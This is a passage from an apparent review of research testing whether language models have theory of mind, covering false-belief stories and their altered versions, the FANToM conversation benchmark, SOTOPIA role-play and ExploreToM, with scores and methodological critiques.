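GPT-4's answers changed with the ending, as people's did. It was more cautious than people when the ending gave no clue, answering that it was unsure in 42 of 90 responses, compared with 28 of 303 for people. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish clearly between the second and third endings, and it always answered that someone had said something they shouldn't have. So its success on the original faux pas test may have come from a bias towards answering that speakers don't know things.

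These experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 could infer what the speaker knew. Strachan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI made it overcautious by training it not to make things up, but they had no version without that training to compare it with. GPT-4 may not have made a mistake at all, since the story doesn't say whether Lisa knew. The same caution may have lowered GPT-4's score in the faux pas test by Shapira and colleagues, where one of the four questions was of this kind.

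They concluded that GPT-4's behavior is consistent with an ability to infer mental states. But people use such inferences to decide what is probably happening, and GPT-4 did so only when the question prompted it to. They also warned that a model can behave like a person even if it thinks differently.

### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

The older children in the study by van Duijn and colleagues took a version of the Imposing Memory test, which asks about several layers of belief. In one story, Sam, who is new in town, asks his classmate Helen where he can buy stamps. She sends him to the wrong place, and he wonders whether she was playing a prank or was confused herself. The children judged statements such as "Helen thought Sam didn't believe she knew where the shop was." Other statements were just as long but tested only their memory of the story. GPT-4 was the only model that clearly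 did better than the children on questions with more layers of belief. Nobody had published this version of the test, so GPT-4 could not have memorised it.

Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), a team mostly from Google, wrote seven new stories about ordinary social situations, such as competition at work or an affair, for *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. Each story came with 20 statements to judge true or false. Ten were about mental states, two for each order from the second to the sixth, and ten were factual statements of matching complexity. The paper counts "I think you believe" as second-order because it includes the speaker's own thought, so its orders are one higher than those used for Sally and Anne.

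The human results came from 29,259 responses by people in the UK, each of whom read one story and judged one statement. A model's answer was "true" or "false", whichever had the higher total probability across the different ways of writing it. GPT-4's overall score on the mental-state statements did not differ significantly from people's. Google's Flan-PaLM did slightly worse than people, and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. On sixth-order statements, GPT-4 did better than people.

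The human score in this study was based on majority votes. If 60% of people judged a true statement to be true, it counted as one correct answer. This raises the human score above a typical person's on statements that most people judge correctly, making it harder for GPT-4 to match, but lowers it on statements that most people get wrong. The method could therefore have exaggerated GPT-4's lead on the sixth order, which people find hardest and for which there were only 14 different statements.

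The team's conclusions became more modest. In the 2024 preprint, they wrote that the best models had a "generalised capacity for ToM". In the journal version (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026), they instead suggested that large models' linguistic abilities may support more complex inferences about minds. They described tests designed for people as a starting point, and noted that researchers still disagree about whether a model has to match only human behaviour or also how people arrive at it.

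GPT-4's success here is hard to reconcile with its failure on the new second-order story that van Duijn and colleagues wrote. The kind of answer required may explain part of the difference, since judging a statement true or false is easier than working out where Anne has gone and explaining why Sally thinks so. The teams also tested GPT-4 more than six months apart, and OpenAI may have changed it in between.

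Both studies suggest that learning to predict text was not enough on its own. Van Duijn and colleagues tested four models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and none matched the children overall. They liken this instruction training to the way people reward a child for communicating cooperatively. Their comparison of models with and without it is rough, because the models also differed in size and some needed differently worded questions. Street and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison with PaLM and Flan-PaLM, which are the same size. Google gave only Flan-PaLM instruction training, and it did significantly better than PaLM. But GPT-3.5 also had this training and did no better than chance. If theory of mind did emerge, this later training probably contributed, along with the next-word prediction that Kosinski points to.

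### Playing against an opponent

In all of these tests, the model reads about other people and answers questions. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (August 2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues instead had models and people play two games that required acting on their predictions. They recruited 251 people and ran four models a total of 2,099 times.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. Shirking is the better choice if the employer doesn't inspect, so the player has to guess what the employer will do. The employer was a program based on how people play. It tracked the player's choices and took into account what its own choices would lead the player to expect. Over 150 rounds, people earned an average of 0.545 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 earned 0.533, which was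 not significantly different.

The other models did much worse unless the team asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. With this request, GPT-4.1's earnings rose from 0.371 to 0.556, level with people's. DeepSeek and Gemini also earned more, but this doesn't show that they understood the employer better, because DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance. DeepSeek had shirked in almost every round, so it could have earned more just by varying its choices.

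The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs with three levels of sophistication. The simplest did not reason about the player's beliefs, and the most sophisticated reasoned about what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people's scores fell slightly while GPT-5's rose.

Sohail and colleagues also tried to identify the strategies behind the choices by checking which of several mathematical models fitted those choices best. In the inspection game, the best-fitting model for both people and GPT-5 was one in which players consider how their own moves change what the opponent expects. But a simulated player using this strategy switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5, so the strategy didn't fully describe GPT-5's play. The team concluded that the language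 models showed clear signs of mentalizing, but that nobody could establish how they did it without access to their inner workings.

The team also admitted that the contest was uneven. The models received a written record of the last ten rounds each time they chose, while people relied on memory and had only three or four seconds to decide. The record is a serious advantage against a program, because a program's moves follow rules. GPT-5 might have found a pattern in the record and exploited it without considering what its opponent believed.

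## What happens when the classic stories are changed?

Kosinski first claimed in February 2023 that theory of mind had emerged in large language models. That same month, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reported what happened when two of Kosinski's stories were changed slightly and given to the same model, davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. The model's answers went from right to wrong. Other researchers then altered the rest of the stories, tested newer models and found more failures. They disagree about the cause, because a model can fail an altered story for reasons that have little to do with theory of mind.

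### Eight small changes

In Kosinski's original story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside, so she should believe the label. In Ullman's version, the bag is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label no longer matters. But when he gave GPT-3.5 this version followed by "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" and 0% to "popcorn".

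He made three more changes to this story, and four to the one in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out:

| Change | Right answer | GPT-3.5's answer (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam cannot read | Not chocolate | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes him | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
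| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| The cat's containers are a glass chest and a clear plastic box | Box | Chest (94%) |
| The cat is *on* the basket, and Mark moves it *onto* the box | Box | Basket (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat | Box | Basket (97%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket (99%) |

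When the cat is on top of the box, John can see it as soon as he comes back and looks around the room. When Mark phones John to tell him about the move, John knows about it without having seen it. GPT-3.5 also failed when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail was sticking out of the box.

The question about Mark barely changes the events of the story. Ullman argued that working out what Mark thinks is as easy as working out what John thinks. But a model trained on many versions of the Sally-Anne test might have learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place, and so give the same answer for both men. GPT-3.5 did so when asked where Mark thinks the cat is. When asked where Mark will look, its answer was less certain, with 54% for the basket and 43% for the box.

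GPT-3.5's answers also depended on details that should not matter. As a second question about the transparent bag, Ullman had the model complete "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating". He first reported that GPT-3.5 got this wrong too, but later found an accidental double space in his story. With a single space, the model correctly preferred "popcorn", by 58% to 36%.

Ullman concluded that GPT-3.5 had probably not learned anything like theory of mind. He compared it to a machine that gets 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, and so has presumably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. He chose not to build a larger set of altered stories, because a future model could train on them and pass without any better understanding.

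### Altering all forty stories

Kosinski replied that two altered stories out of 40 proved little. Shapira and colleagues, who first posted their study in May 2023, met this objection by applying Ullman's changes to the whole set wherever they fitted. The altered stories formed one of the six tests they gave to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and the Israeli company AI21:

| Test | What it asks about | Best score | Always giving the most common answer |
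|---|---|---|---|
| TriangleCOPA | Feelings and motives of animated shapes | 96% (Flan-T5-XXL) | 52% |
| SocialIQa | Motives and reactions in everyday situations | 86% (Flan-T5-XXL) | 36% |
| ToMi | Computer-generated Sally-Anne stories | 81% (three Flan models) | 56% |
| Epistemic reasoning | What follows from "knows" and "thinks" | 63% (three AI21 models) | 63% |
| Adv-CSFB | Kosinski's stories, original and altered | 79% (davinci-003) | 32% |
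| FauxPas-EAI | Tactless remarks, with control stories | 74% (GPT-4) | 55% |

These scores are for single questions and come from the study's main table. According to the paper's text, GPT-3.5 is the best model on ToMi and GPT-4 is the best on SocialIQa, but in the table, Google's Flan models score higher than both.

The epistemic reasoning test is more about logic than stories. For example, if John knows that Ann thinks there is milk in the kitchen, then Ann does think so, but if John only thinks that Ann knows there is milk, we can't conclude anything about Ann. No model did better on this test than a program that always gave the same answer. On ToMi, the second-smallest model in the Flan-T5 family scored 81%, while GPT-4 scored 70%. Such a small model seems unlikely to have understood beliefs better than GPT-4, so ToMi scores probably depend on more than understanding beliefs.

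Adv-CSFB (adversarial common sense with false belief) has 183 items based on Kosinski's 40 stories. Of these items, 110 are about contents and 73 are about transfer. One researcher wrote each new item and another checked it. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly on the original transfer stories, and 83.3% when someone told the character about the move. It scored 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object, and 0% when the containers were transparent or "in" was changed to "on".

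An older OpenAI model, davinci-002, did better on several of these alterations. It scored 93.8% on questions about the other person, 71.4% with "on" and 66.7% with transparent containers. Davinci-003 also beat GPT-4 on Adv-CSFB as a whole, by 79% to 75%. Newer models were better at the standard story but worse at some of its variations, as one would expect if they had learned it too well.

But the comparison between old and new models has weaknesses. The 73 transfer items cover five versions of the stories, an average of fewer than 15 per version, so a few answers can change a percentage considerably. Shapira and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes replied "both" or "none of the above" instead of picking an option, so some of the models' apparent errors may have been refusals to choose. Even so, a score of 0% on a question with two options is far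 below what guessing would produce.

In the stories about contents, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than earlier models when the container was transparent, when the character could not read and when she had written the label herself. (The paper describes the transparent-container result as both an improvement and a decline, but a later study that repeated the test quotes a score of 18.8% for both models, which supports the decline.) Both models did well on the true-belief controls, in which the label is correct. A solver that repeated the label every time would produce much the same pattern.

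### Kosinski's stories and ToMi

Shapira and colleagues also wanted to know whether models did as well on Sally-Anne stories that followed the usual plot less closely. ToMi's stories sometimes leave out or repeat information, and in some the character knows that the object has been moved. To make a dataset they called ToMi′, the team took 30 of these stories and rewrote their questions as sentences to complete, the format Kosinski had used.

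GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's transfer stories but 20% on ToMi′. Without the second-order questions, which Kosinski's stories don't have, its ToMi′ score was 52%. Davinci-003 also scored 87% on Kosinski's stories, but only 10% on ToMi′, or 21% without the second-order questions.

The marking probably exaggerates the gap. Davinci-003's figures for ToMi′ match the joint scores in the paper's appendix, which tend to be low when each story has six questions. Counted one by one, davinci-003 answered 61.6% of the first-order questions and 25% of the second-order ones correctly, along with nearly all the questions about where the object was or had been. It had clearly followed the events and was still getting the beliefs wrong. (GPT-3.5's results are less certain, because its score without second-order questions is 48% in one table and 41.3% in another.)

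Shapira and colleagues give an example of ChatGPT failing on a true-belief story. Natalie and Michal are in a room. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal takes it out and puts it in box B. ChatGPT said that Natalie would look in box A because she "did not witness Michal moving the ring". Nothing in the story suggests this. Natalie never leaves the room, though the story doesn't explicitly state that she was watching.

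When the team compared ways of asking the original ToMi questions, the method had little effect. Ma, Gao and Xu (2023) found more variation in *ToMChallenges*, where they gave GPT-4 and two older models several kinds of question about Sally-Anne and Smarties stories. The models behaved inconsistently across both prompts and tasks. Shapira and colleagues accepted that GPT-4 might do better on the altered stories if asked to reason step by step. They did not try this on Adv-CSFB because Kosinski had claimed that theory of mind appeared without such help, and because the instructions might reveal how to solve the problem, as von Osten's movements had cued Hans.

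### The case for shortcuts

Shapira and colleagues inferred that the models were relying on shortcuts. Someone who understands why Sam is wrong about the bag should also understand why she is right once she can see into it. A model that gets the first story right and the second wrong probably reached its first answer without that understanding.

A model could easily use a shortcut on Kosinski's stories. In one, a bottle of beer is labeled "wine", and in another, a hard drive of audio files is labeled "video files". The two stories match almost phrase by phrase, so a model that can complete one can complete the other by changing the nouns. Ullman's alterations leave most of the phrases in place, so a model that relies on the overall pattern will still give the usual answer.

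Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might favour that answer. One is reporting bias. People rarely write about someone who looks into a clear bag and correctly sees popcorn, so a language model learns to predict a surprise. The other is that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to be helpful. A helpful listener assumes that speakers mention things for a reason, and may conclude that a label matters because the story includes it.

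However, no single shortcut explains all the results. GPT-4 scored 83.3% on stories in which someone told the character that the object had been moved, and it would have failed these if it always named the place where the character had left the object. GPT-3.5 attributed false beliefs to characters who should have known the truth in the altered stories, but it answered only 46% of the false-belief questions on ToMi correctly. It must have been responding to some difference in wording between the tests.

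The team also could not show that the models had memorised test questions. They compared GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores on SocialIQa's public questions with their scores on a set that its creators had kept secret. They found no significant difference and called the result inconclusive. A model can also learn the pattern of the Sally-Anne test without having seen the specific questions it is tested on.

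### What else the altered stories test

Ullman assumed people would find his altered stories trivial, but the 757 people Strachan and colleagues tested failed half of them. The team could not tell whether people and models had stuck to the familiar plot or overlooked a physical fact, such as that clear plastic is see-through.

Ullman later acknowledged this problem in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, written with Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa. They argue that altered stories place extra demands on the reader. The story of the transparent bag, for example, requires some physics as well as an inference about Sam, an objection Kosinski had also raised. They add that models still did significantly worse than people on these stories, so human errors explain only part of the result.

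They also point out that a written story draws attention to things that an acted-out scene does not. When children watch puppets, nobody has to mention that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag. A reader who is told this will wonder why and may decide that Sam has to rely on the label. In one Adv-CSFB item, a hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label reads "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The word "confusingly" suggests that somebody will be confused, which may lead a model to pick the wrong answer.

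Some of Ullman's own stories have similar problems. He kept the sentence "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away" in the version where Mark has phoned John to tell him about the cat. It was accurate in the original but seems to contradict the phone call. In another story, Sam cannot read or see into the bag, so she has no reason to believe that it holds either popcorn or chocolate. The sensible answer is that she doesn't know, but the only options are "popcorn" and "chocolate".

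It is also odd to ask where John "will look" for a cat he can see from the door. Schidelko and Rakoczy blamed similarly pointless questions for children's errors on true-belief controls. De Haan and colleagues introduced another oddity when they rewrote the stories to test reasoning models, replacing the transparent bag with a shoe box made of "see-through cardboard".

Shapira and colleagues acknowledged that some failures might come from missing physical knowledge or ambiguous questions. But they argued that a model should understand questions as people do, and that models had also failed ToMi′, which has no transparent containers. Answering the question about the person who moved the object doesn't require physical knowledge either. GPT-4's score of 68.8% on that question is much less dramatic than its 0% on the transparent containers, but it is probably a better measure of how well the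 model attributed beliefs.

### Spelling out the missing step

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out exactly where the models went wrong. They added one small piece of information at a time to a story and checked whether the answer improved, a method they call SCALPEL. If a model fails because it doesn't make a certain inference, stating that inference in the story should help.

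They used 14 of the stories about transparent containers. In one, Anna finds ice cream in a clear container with the label "jam" and is delighted. The model then has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Since she can see what she has found, the answer should be ice cream. The team ran every version of each story 20 times and swapped the contents and the label to check that the model didn't just prefer one of the words:

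| Wording | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is see-through | 19% | 20% |
| The container is transparent, and anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna reads the label, looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

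Explaining transparency made no difference. Stating that Anna looked at the container helped, but both models still scored below chance. GPT-4 did much better only when the story also stated that she recognised what was inside. It then solved 11 of the 14 stories by a stricter measure similar to Kosinski's.

The added sentence might have helped for other reasons. It lengthens the story and puts more words between the label and the question. It also mentions Anna's mental state, which might make the model more likely to take it into account. Pi and colleagues tested both possibilities on GPT-4 but couldn't test them on GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the version they had used. GPT-4 scored 27% when Anna recognises what the container "says" instead of what is inside, and 56% when she "visualizes" the contents. Both changes helped a little, but neither came close to 90%.

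Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns. Their versions were no more like Kosinski's originals than the versions GPT-4 had failed, so it could not have improved by recognising a familiar story. But they thought its theory of mind was not robust, because a person would infer that someone who looks into a clear container knows what is in it.

*Understanding Large Language Models* interprets the study more favourably. It attributes many of the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the world, since a language model has never seen a transparent bag, rather than to an inability to represent beliefs. This explanation doesn't fit the results well. If GPT-4 had only been missing a fact about transparent containers, telling it that anyone could see inside should have helped. It had more trouble inferring what Anna knew from what she could see. The ordinary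 Sally-Anne test requires the same inference, since Sally is wrong about where the marble is only because she did not see it move.

The sentence that worked also nearly gives the answer away. Once the model has read that Anna recognises the ice cream, it only has to connect this with her delight, not work out what she knows. So the 90% result shows that GPT-4 could use a mental state supplied by the story, but it is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 could infer one. Since Pi and colleagues examined only the transparent containers, their study can't explain why GPT-4 also made mistakes about the person who had moved the object.

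Ullman and his co-authors recommend that future tests include controls for such extra demands and compare models with people who have actually taken the test. They make an exception for products that could cause emotional or physical harm. Developers may reasonably want these products to pass the hardest versions, regardless of whether a failure would come from a poor grasp of physics or poor theory of mind.

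## Can models track who knows what in a conversation?

In a false-belief story, a single word from the narrator can give the answer away. A transcript of a conversation has no narrator, so a reader has to work out what each person knows by tracking who was present for each remark.

FANToM, which Kim and colleagues presented in December 2023, tests whether language models can track who knows what in a conversation. It contains about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations that people leave and rejoin. Anyone who leaves misses part of the conversation, so some participants know things that others don't. An assistant in a group chat would have to track these differences to avoid repeating a secret to the wrong person.

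### Writing the conversations

A language model wrote the conversations one part at a time. Kim and colleagues chose a topic, such as pets, and divided it into subtopics, such as breed and favourite food. They told the model that two or three named people had just met at a social event and were discussing the first subtopic. For each new subtopic, they picked someone at random to leave or join, with no more than five people talking at once. Anyone who left gave one of 64 ready-made reasons, such as an expiring parking meter or a pet that needed attention. When someone came back, the instructions told the model not to mention details from the earlier talk, since the person returning would then have learned what she had missed. (The paper names OpenAI's davinci-003 as the model that wrote the conversations, but the team's online repository credits GPT-4.)

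GPT-4 then compared the part of the conversation that the returning person had missed with the part after her return, and summarised what the others had said only in her absence. From this summary it wrote three factual questions, each with two answers, one based on the conversation she had missed and one based only on what she had heard. Paid workers checked the results, and the team removed about 8.6% of the question sets for errors.

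### Kailey and Linda's dog

In one conversation, Kailey is away when Linda says what breed her dog is. Kailey then comes back, and nobody mentions the breed again. The factual question is what breed Linda's dog is, and anyone with the transcript can look up the answer. Kim and colleagues turned this one question into six about what people believe or know:

| Type | Question | How the model answers | Right answer |
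|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | What breed does Kailey believe Linda's dog is? | Chooses between two statements | Kailey doesn't know |
| Belief | The same question | In its own words | Kailey doesn't know |
| Answerability | Who knows the correct answer to the factual question? | Lists names | Linda and those who stayed |
| Answerability | Does Kailey know the correct answer to it? | Yes or no | No |
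| Information access | Who knows this information? (The test states the breed.) | Lists names | Linda and those who stayed |
| Information access | Does Kailey know this information? | Yes or no | No |

To answer any of the six questions, the model has to work out who was there when Linda talked about her dog. For the answerability questions, it must first find the breed itself before deciding who knows it. The test also asks the yes-or-no questions about the other people in the conversation.

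The wrong answer to the belief questions is that Kailey believes the dog is the breed Linda named. Kim and colleagues deliberately made wrong answers like this one share more words with the transcript than the right answers do. A model that finds the most relevant sentence and copies it will therefore get the factual question right and the belief questions wrong.

Sometimes the right answer is that the person believes something different, rather than that they don't know. In another conversation, Anna tells Sabrina that she got through hard workouts by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. Gina then returns and hears Anna say that she likes upbeat songs that motivate her. According to the answer key, Gina believes that Anna motivated herself with the songs. This answer is more debatable than the one about the dog, because a cautious reader might say that Gina doesn't know.

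Some of the belief questions are second-order, such as what David thinks Kailey believes about the dog. Without a chain of thought, every model the team compared did better on these than on first-order questions. GPT-4 wrote the answers to both kinds of question from the same two answers to the factual question, so a model that ignored David and answered for Kailey would usually be right. The higher scores therefore probably don't reflect skill with nested beliefs.

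### The 2023 results

Kim and colleagues' main measures are joint scores. To solve a set under the All* score, a model has to answer all six types of question about the same piece of information correctly. The All score leaves out the belief question that the model answers in its own words, and the team used it to compare models with people. Models received either a short version of each conversation, with only the relevant parts, or the full version, which averaged more than 500 words. These are the All scores on the short versions:

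| | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87.5% | – |
| GPT-4, tested in June 2023 | 12.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4, tested in October 2023 | 4.1% | 14.8% |
| davinci-003 | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| ChatGPT | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| Llama-2 Chat 70B | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The team added "let's think step by step" to the question to prompt a chain of thought. This roughly doubled GPT-4's score in June, but the model still scored about 60 percentage points below people. Both GPT-4 tests used the version that OpenAI labelled 0613, so performance could differ even under the same label.

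Training Flan-T5-XL, a small Google model, on examples from FANToM raised its All score from 0.1% to 53.7%, the highest of any model. It scored 93.4% on the two-option belief questions, about the same as people, but often got another question about the same fact wrong. Under the All* score, which also counts answers in the model's own words, it solved only 26.5% of the sets.

Models did worse on the full conversations, where they also had to find the relevant part. GPT-4's June score with a chain of thought fell from 26.6% to 15.4%, and the trained Flan-T5-XL fell from 53.7% to 47.1%. The paper gives identical October results for GPT-4 on the full conversations with and without a chain of thought, which looks like a copying error. By 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 67.4% on a sample of the sets, according to an online post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*.

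### Illusory theory of mind

Kim and colleagues say a model has "illusory theory of mind" when it answers some questions correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning. In June 2023, without a chain of thought, GPT-4 answered 90% of the yes-or-no questions about information access correctly and 73% of the two-option belief questions. But it correctly listed everyone who had the information only 36% of the time. A model that correctly tracked who was in the room should be able to answer all three kinds of question.

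Kim and colleagues go too far when they call the list questions prerequisites for the belief questions. To say what Kailey believes about the dog, a model only has to know that Kailey was out, but to list everyone who knows the breed, it has to be right about each person. One mistake makes the whole list wrong, and the All score is even stricter. De Haan and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models was most noticeable on FANToM, and they suspect that this kind of scoring accentuates other models' inconsistency.

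The length of the lists can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 was also inconsistent about individual people. When the team counted each character separately, it answered all six types of question correctly for just 53% of them in June, or 59% with a chain of thought. Its answers to the answerability and information-access questions about the same character agreed only 67% of the time, or 73% with a chain of thought.

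Some models seem to have simply repeated the fact. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored higher than any other model on the factual questions, but it got only 29% of the belief questions right when it answered in its own words. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the low score suggests that the model was drawn to the wrong answer.

The repository, which Kim and colleagues updated with newer models in 2024, has even clearer evidence of this. It includes control conversations in which nobody misses anything. GPT-4 Turbo, answering belief questions in its own words, scored 95.8% on the controls and 12.5% on the ordinary conversations. A program that always repeated what Linda had said about her dog would score 100% on the controls and 0% on the ordinary conversations.

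The controls also show that a low All score isn't entirely due to poor theory of mind. GPT-4 Turbo's All score was 1.6% on the ordinary conversations and only 18.4% on the controls, where it would have been right to answer that everyone knew everything. Some of its failures must have come from the format of the questions or from having to answer so many without a mistake. For GPT-4o, the repository lists 2.0% on the ordinary conversations and 45.5% on the controls. The 45.5% is doubtful, because the same table gives GPT-4o only 17.5% for getting all the answerability questions right, and the All score includes those questions.

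### Who gets left in or out

When models listed the people who knew something, they more often included someone who had been absent than left out someone who had been present. The first error would mean listing Kailey among the people who know the dog's breed. With a chain of thought, models included fewer absent people, but most models also left out more people who had been present.

A chain of thought would produce the same pattern if it only made a model more cautious about saying that someone knew something. Caution can't explain everything, though, since GPT-4's June score on the information-access lists rose from 36% to 64%. Models also denied that an informed person knew something more often when answering yes or no than when making a list.

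In *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?*, an account for general readers, Kim (2023) concluded that theory of mind had not yet "emerged in any manner" in language models. The evidence doesn't support a claim that broad. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 answered 81% of the two-option belief questions correctly, even though the wrong answer shared more words with the text. Kim's narrower conclusion, that no model had a coherent theory of mind, fits the results much better.

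### The limits of FANToM

The human score of 87.5% comes from 11 student volunteers, who solved 28 of 32 sets, with one person answering each set. Two more mistakes would have lowered the score to about 81%. The models of 2023 were so far behind that this wouldn't change the comparison much, but it matters more for a model that scores 67%.

FANToM is also limited to small talk among strangers. Kim and colleagues point out that reasoning about family, friends or coworkers can be more complicated. For example, Kailey could have met Linda's dog last week, so we couldn't assume she doesn't know its breed just because she left the room.

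Because a model wrote the conversations, some of them don't quite make sense, and the checks did not catch every problem. The 2026 post describes one in which Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, and later Nina comes in and says that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The test question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. The official answer is no, because Nina was absent when he explained it. A model answered yes because Collin seemed to think Nina was Elena, and that answer is arguably better than the official one.

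FANToM also tests the model only as an observer. The model reads the whole conversation and then answers questions about it. A participant hears only part of a conversation and has to decide what to say or ask next, without being told that it matters who knows what.

### Scripts and separate speakers

Three of the FANToM researchers, Xuhui Zhou, Hyunwoo Kim and Maarten Sap, later worked on *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024). They and their colleagues wanted to know whether a model that can write a convincing conversation between two people can also play one of them.

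One study used SOTOPIA, a collection of role-playing exercises with 40 characters and 90 social situations. Both players know the situation, but each has a private goal. In one exercise, a seller is asking $100 for an antique chair, and a buyer wants to get it for $80. The characters also have personalities, jobs and secrets.

The team ran the exercises in three ways:

- **Script:** one model sees both characters' goals and secrets and writes the whole conversation.
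- **Agents:** two copies of a model play one character each and take turns, without seeing the other's private information.
- **Mindreaders:** two copies play as in Agents, but each can also see the other's goal and secrets.

They tested GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, and ran 450 conversations for each model in each mode. GPT-4 then judged how fully the characters had achieved their goals, on a scale from 0 to 10:

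| Model | Agents | Mindreaders | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

Both models did best when writing a script and worst when playing separate characters with private information. The pattern was the same when the team removed the characters' backgrounds and left only their names.

The difference between Agents and Mindreaders is the best measure of how much hiding information lowers performance, because the two modes are otherwise the same. This difference accounts for nearly all of Mixtral's advantage in writing scripts, but only about a third of GPT-3.5's. The rest of GPT-3.5's advantage must have come from other differences between the modes, such as letting one writer control both characters.

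### Finding Jacob

In one exercise, Donovan and Benjamin meet at a party and try to find out whether they have a friend in common. Each has a list of his friends, with their hobbies and employers, and Jacob is on both lists. They are told not to simply recite the names.

A model writing a script can see both lists. In one script, Donovan makes small talk and then asks whether Benjamin knows Jacob, who is the friend they share. In scripts for this kind of exercise, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through on average, compared with 39% when separate agents played the characters. The scripts succeed partly because the characters act on information they shouldn't have. In these exercises, the Mindreaders did about as well as the scripts, and both did significantly better than the Agents, which suggests that the hidden lists were the Agents' main obstacle.

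In bargaining, by contrast, the Mindreaders did significantly worse than the scripts, even though they knew the other side's price. Scripted buyers and sellers reached a deal 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate agents. Zhou and colleagues think the scripts were too agreeable, and a buyer who walks away from a bad price may be acting sensibly. The instructions may also have contributed, since they told the agents they could leave if they got bored or lost patience, while the scriptwriter's instructions only listed leaving as a possible action.

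Graduate students who compared pairs of conversations found the scripts more natural than the agents' conversations, which were often wordy and repetitive. The team therefore trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts to see if it would become a better agent. Its average score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, its turns became shorter, and the students no longer clearly preferred the scripts.

But the model had learned the scripts' habits along with their style. It now closed 93% of its sales, almost exactly the scripts' rate, while barely improving at finding mutual friends. In one conversation, the trained model has Donovan ask about Chris and then about Demetrius, neither of whom Benjamin knows. A scriptwriter can name a friend early because it has seen both lists. An agent that copies this is guessing, when it could ask where Benjamin's friends work or what they do for fun.

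These results are a reason to be cautious about using conversations written by a single model as training data or as evidence of social skill. It isn't always obvious which method researchers have used. Zhou and colleagues had to look through the code of a well-known 2023 simulation by Joon Sung Park and colleagues to discover that an early version had one model write the whole conversation. They recommend that researchers report how much each simulated person can see. A single model also wrote FANToM's conversations, so the team had to tell it not to let returning characters hear what they had missed.

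The study is weaker as evidence about theory of mind. GPT-4 did the scoring and may have been biased, although earlier work found that its judgements of goals agreed well with people's. More importantly, Zhou and colleagues did not have people do the same exercises. Two people at a party would also take longer to discover that they both know Jacob than an author who can see both lists would.

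## Which step fails: following events, inferring beliefs or acting on them?

To say where Sally will look for her marble, a person has to follow what happened to it, notice who saw it move, infer what Sally now believes and predict what she will do. Someone playing a game against Sally also has to choose their own move. A wrong answer about Sally doesn't show which of these steps went wrong. Since 2024, several teams have tested the steps separately and found models that get an early step right and a later one wrong.

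### Following events

ToMi's generated stories all have much the same plot, so a model can do well by learning the pattern. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes ExploreToM, a program that instead searches for stories a particular model gets wrong.

ExploreToM treats a story as a list of actions. People can enter or leave a room, move an object to another container or room, change it in some way (by salting an apple, for example), chat about a topic, or tell others a fact, either privately or in front of everyone present. Each action has conditions, so Beth can leave the kitchen only if she is in it. Each action also updates three records:

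- **The world:** where every person and object really is.
- **First-order beliefs:** what each person believes about the world.
- **Second-order beliefs:** what each person thinks each other person believes.

When Beth leaves the kitchen, for instance, everyone who remains there believes that she has gone and that the others in the room know it too. People elsewhere still believe she is in the kitchen, since they have no reason to think otherwise.

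One story that the program generated takes place in a study. Sarah puts a prototype in a metal filing cabinet while David is in the room. Three more actions follow:

| | Where the prototype is | David believes | Sarah believes | David thinks Sarah believes | Sarah thinks David believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet |
| 1. David leaves | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet |
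| 2. Mark enters | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet |
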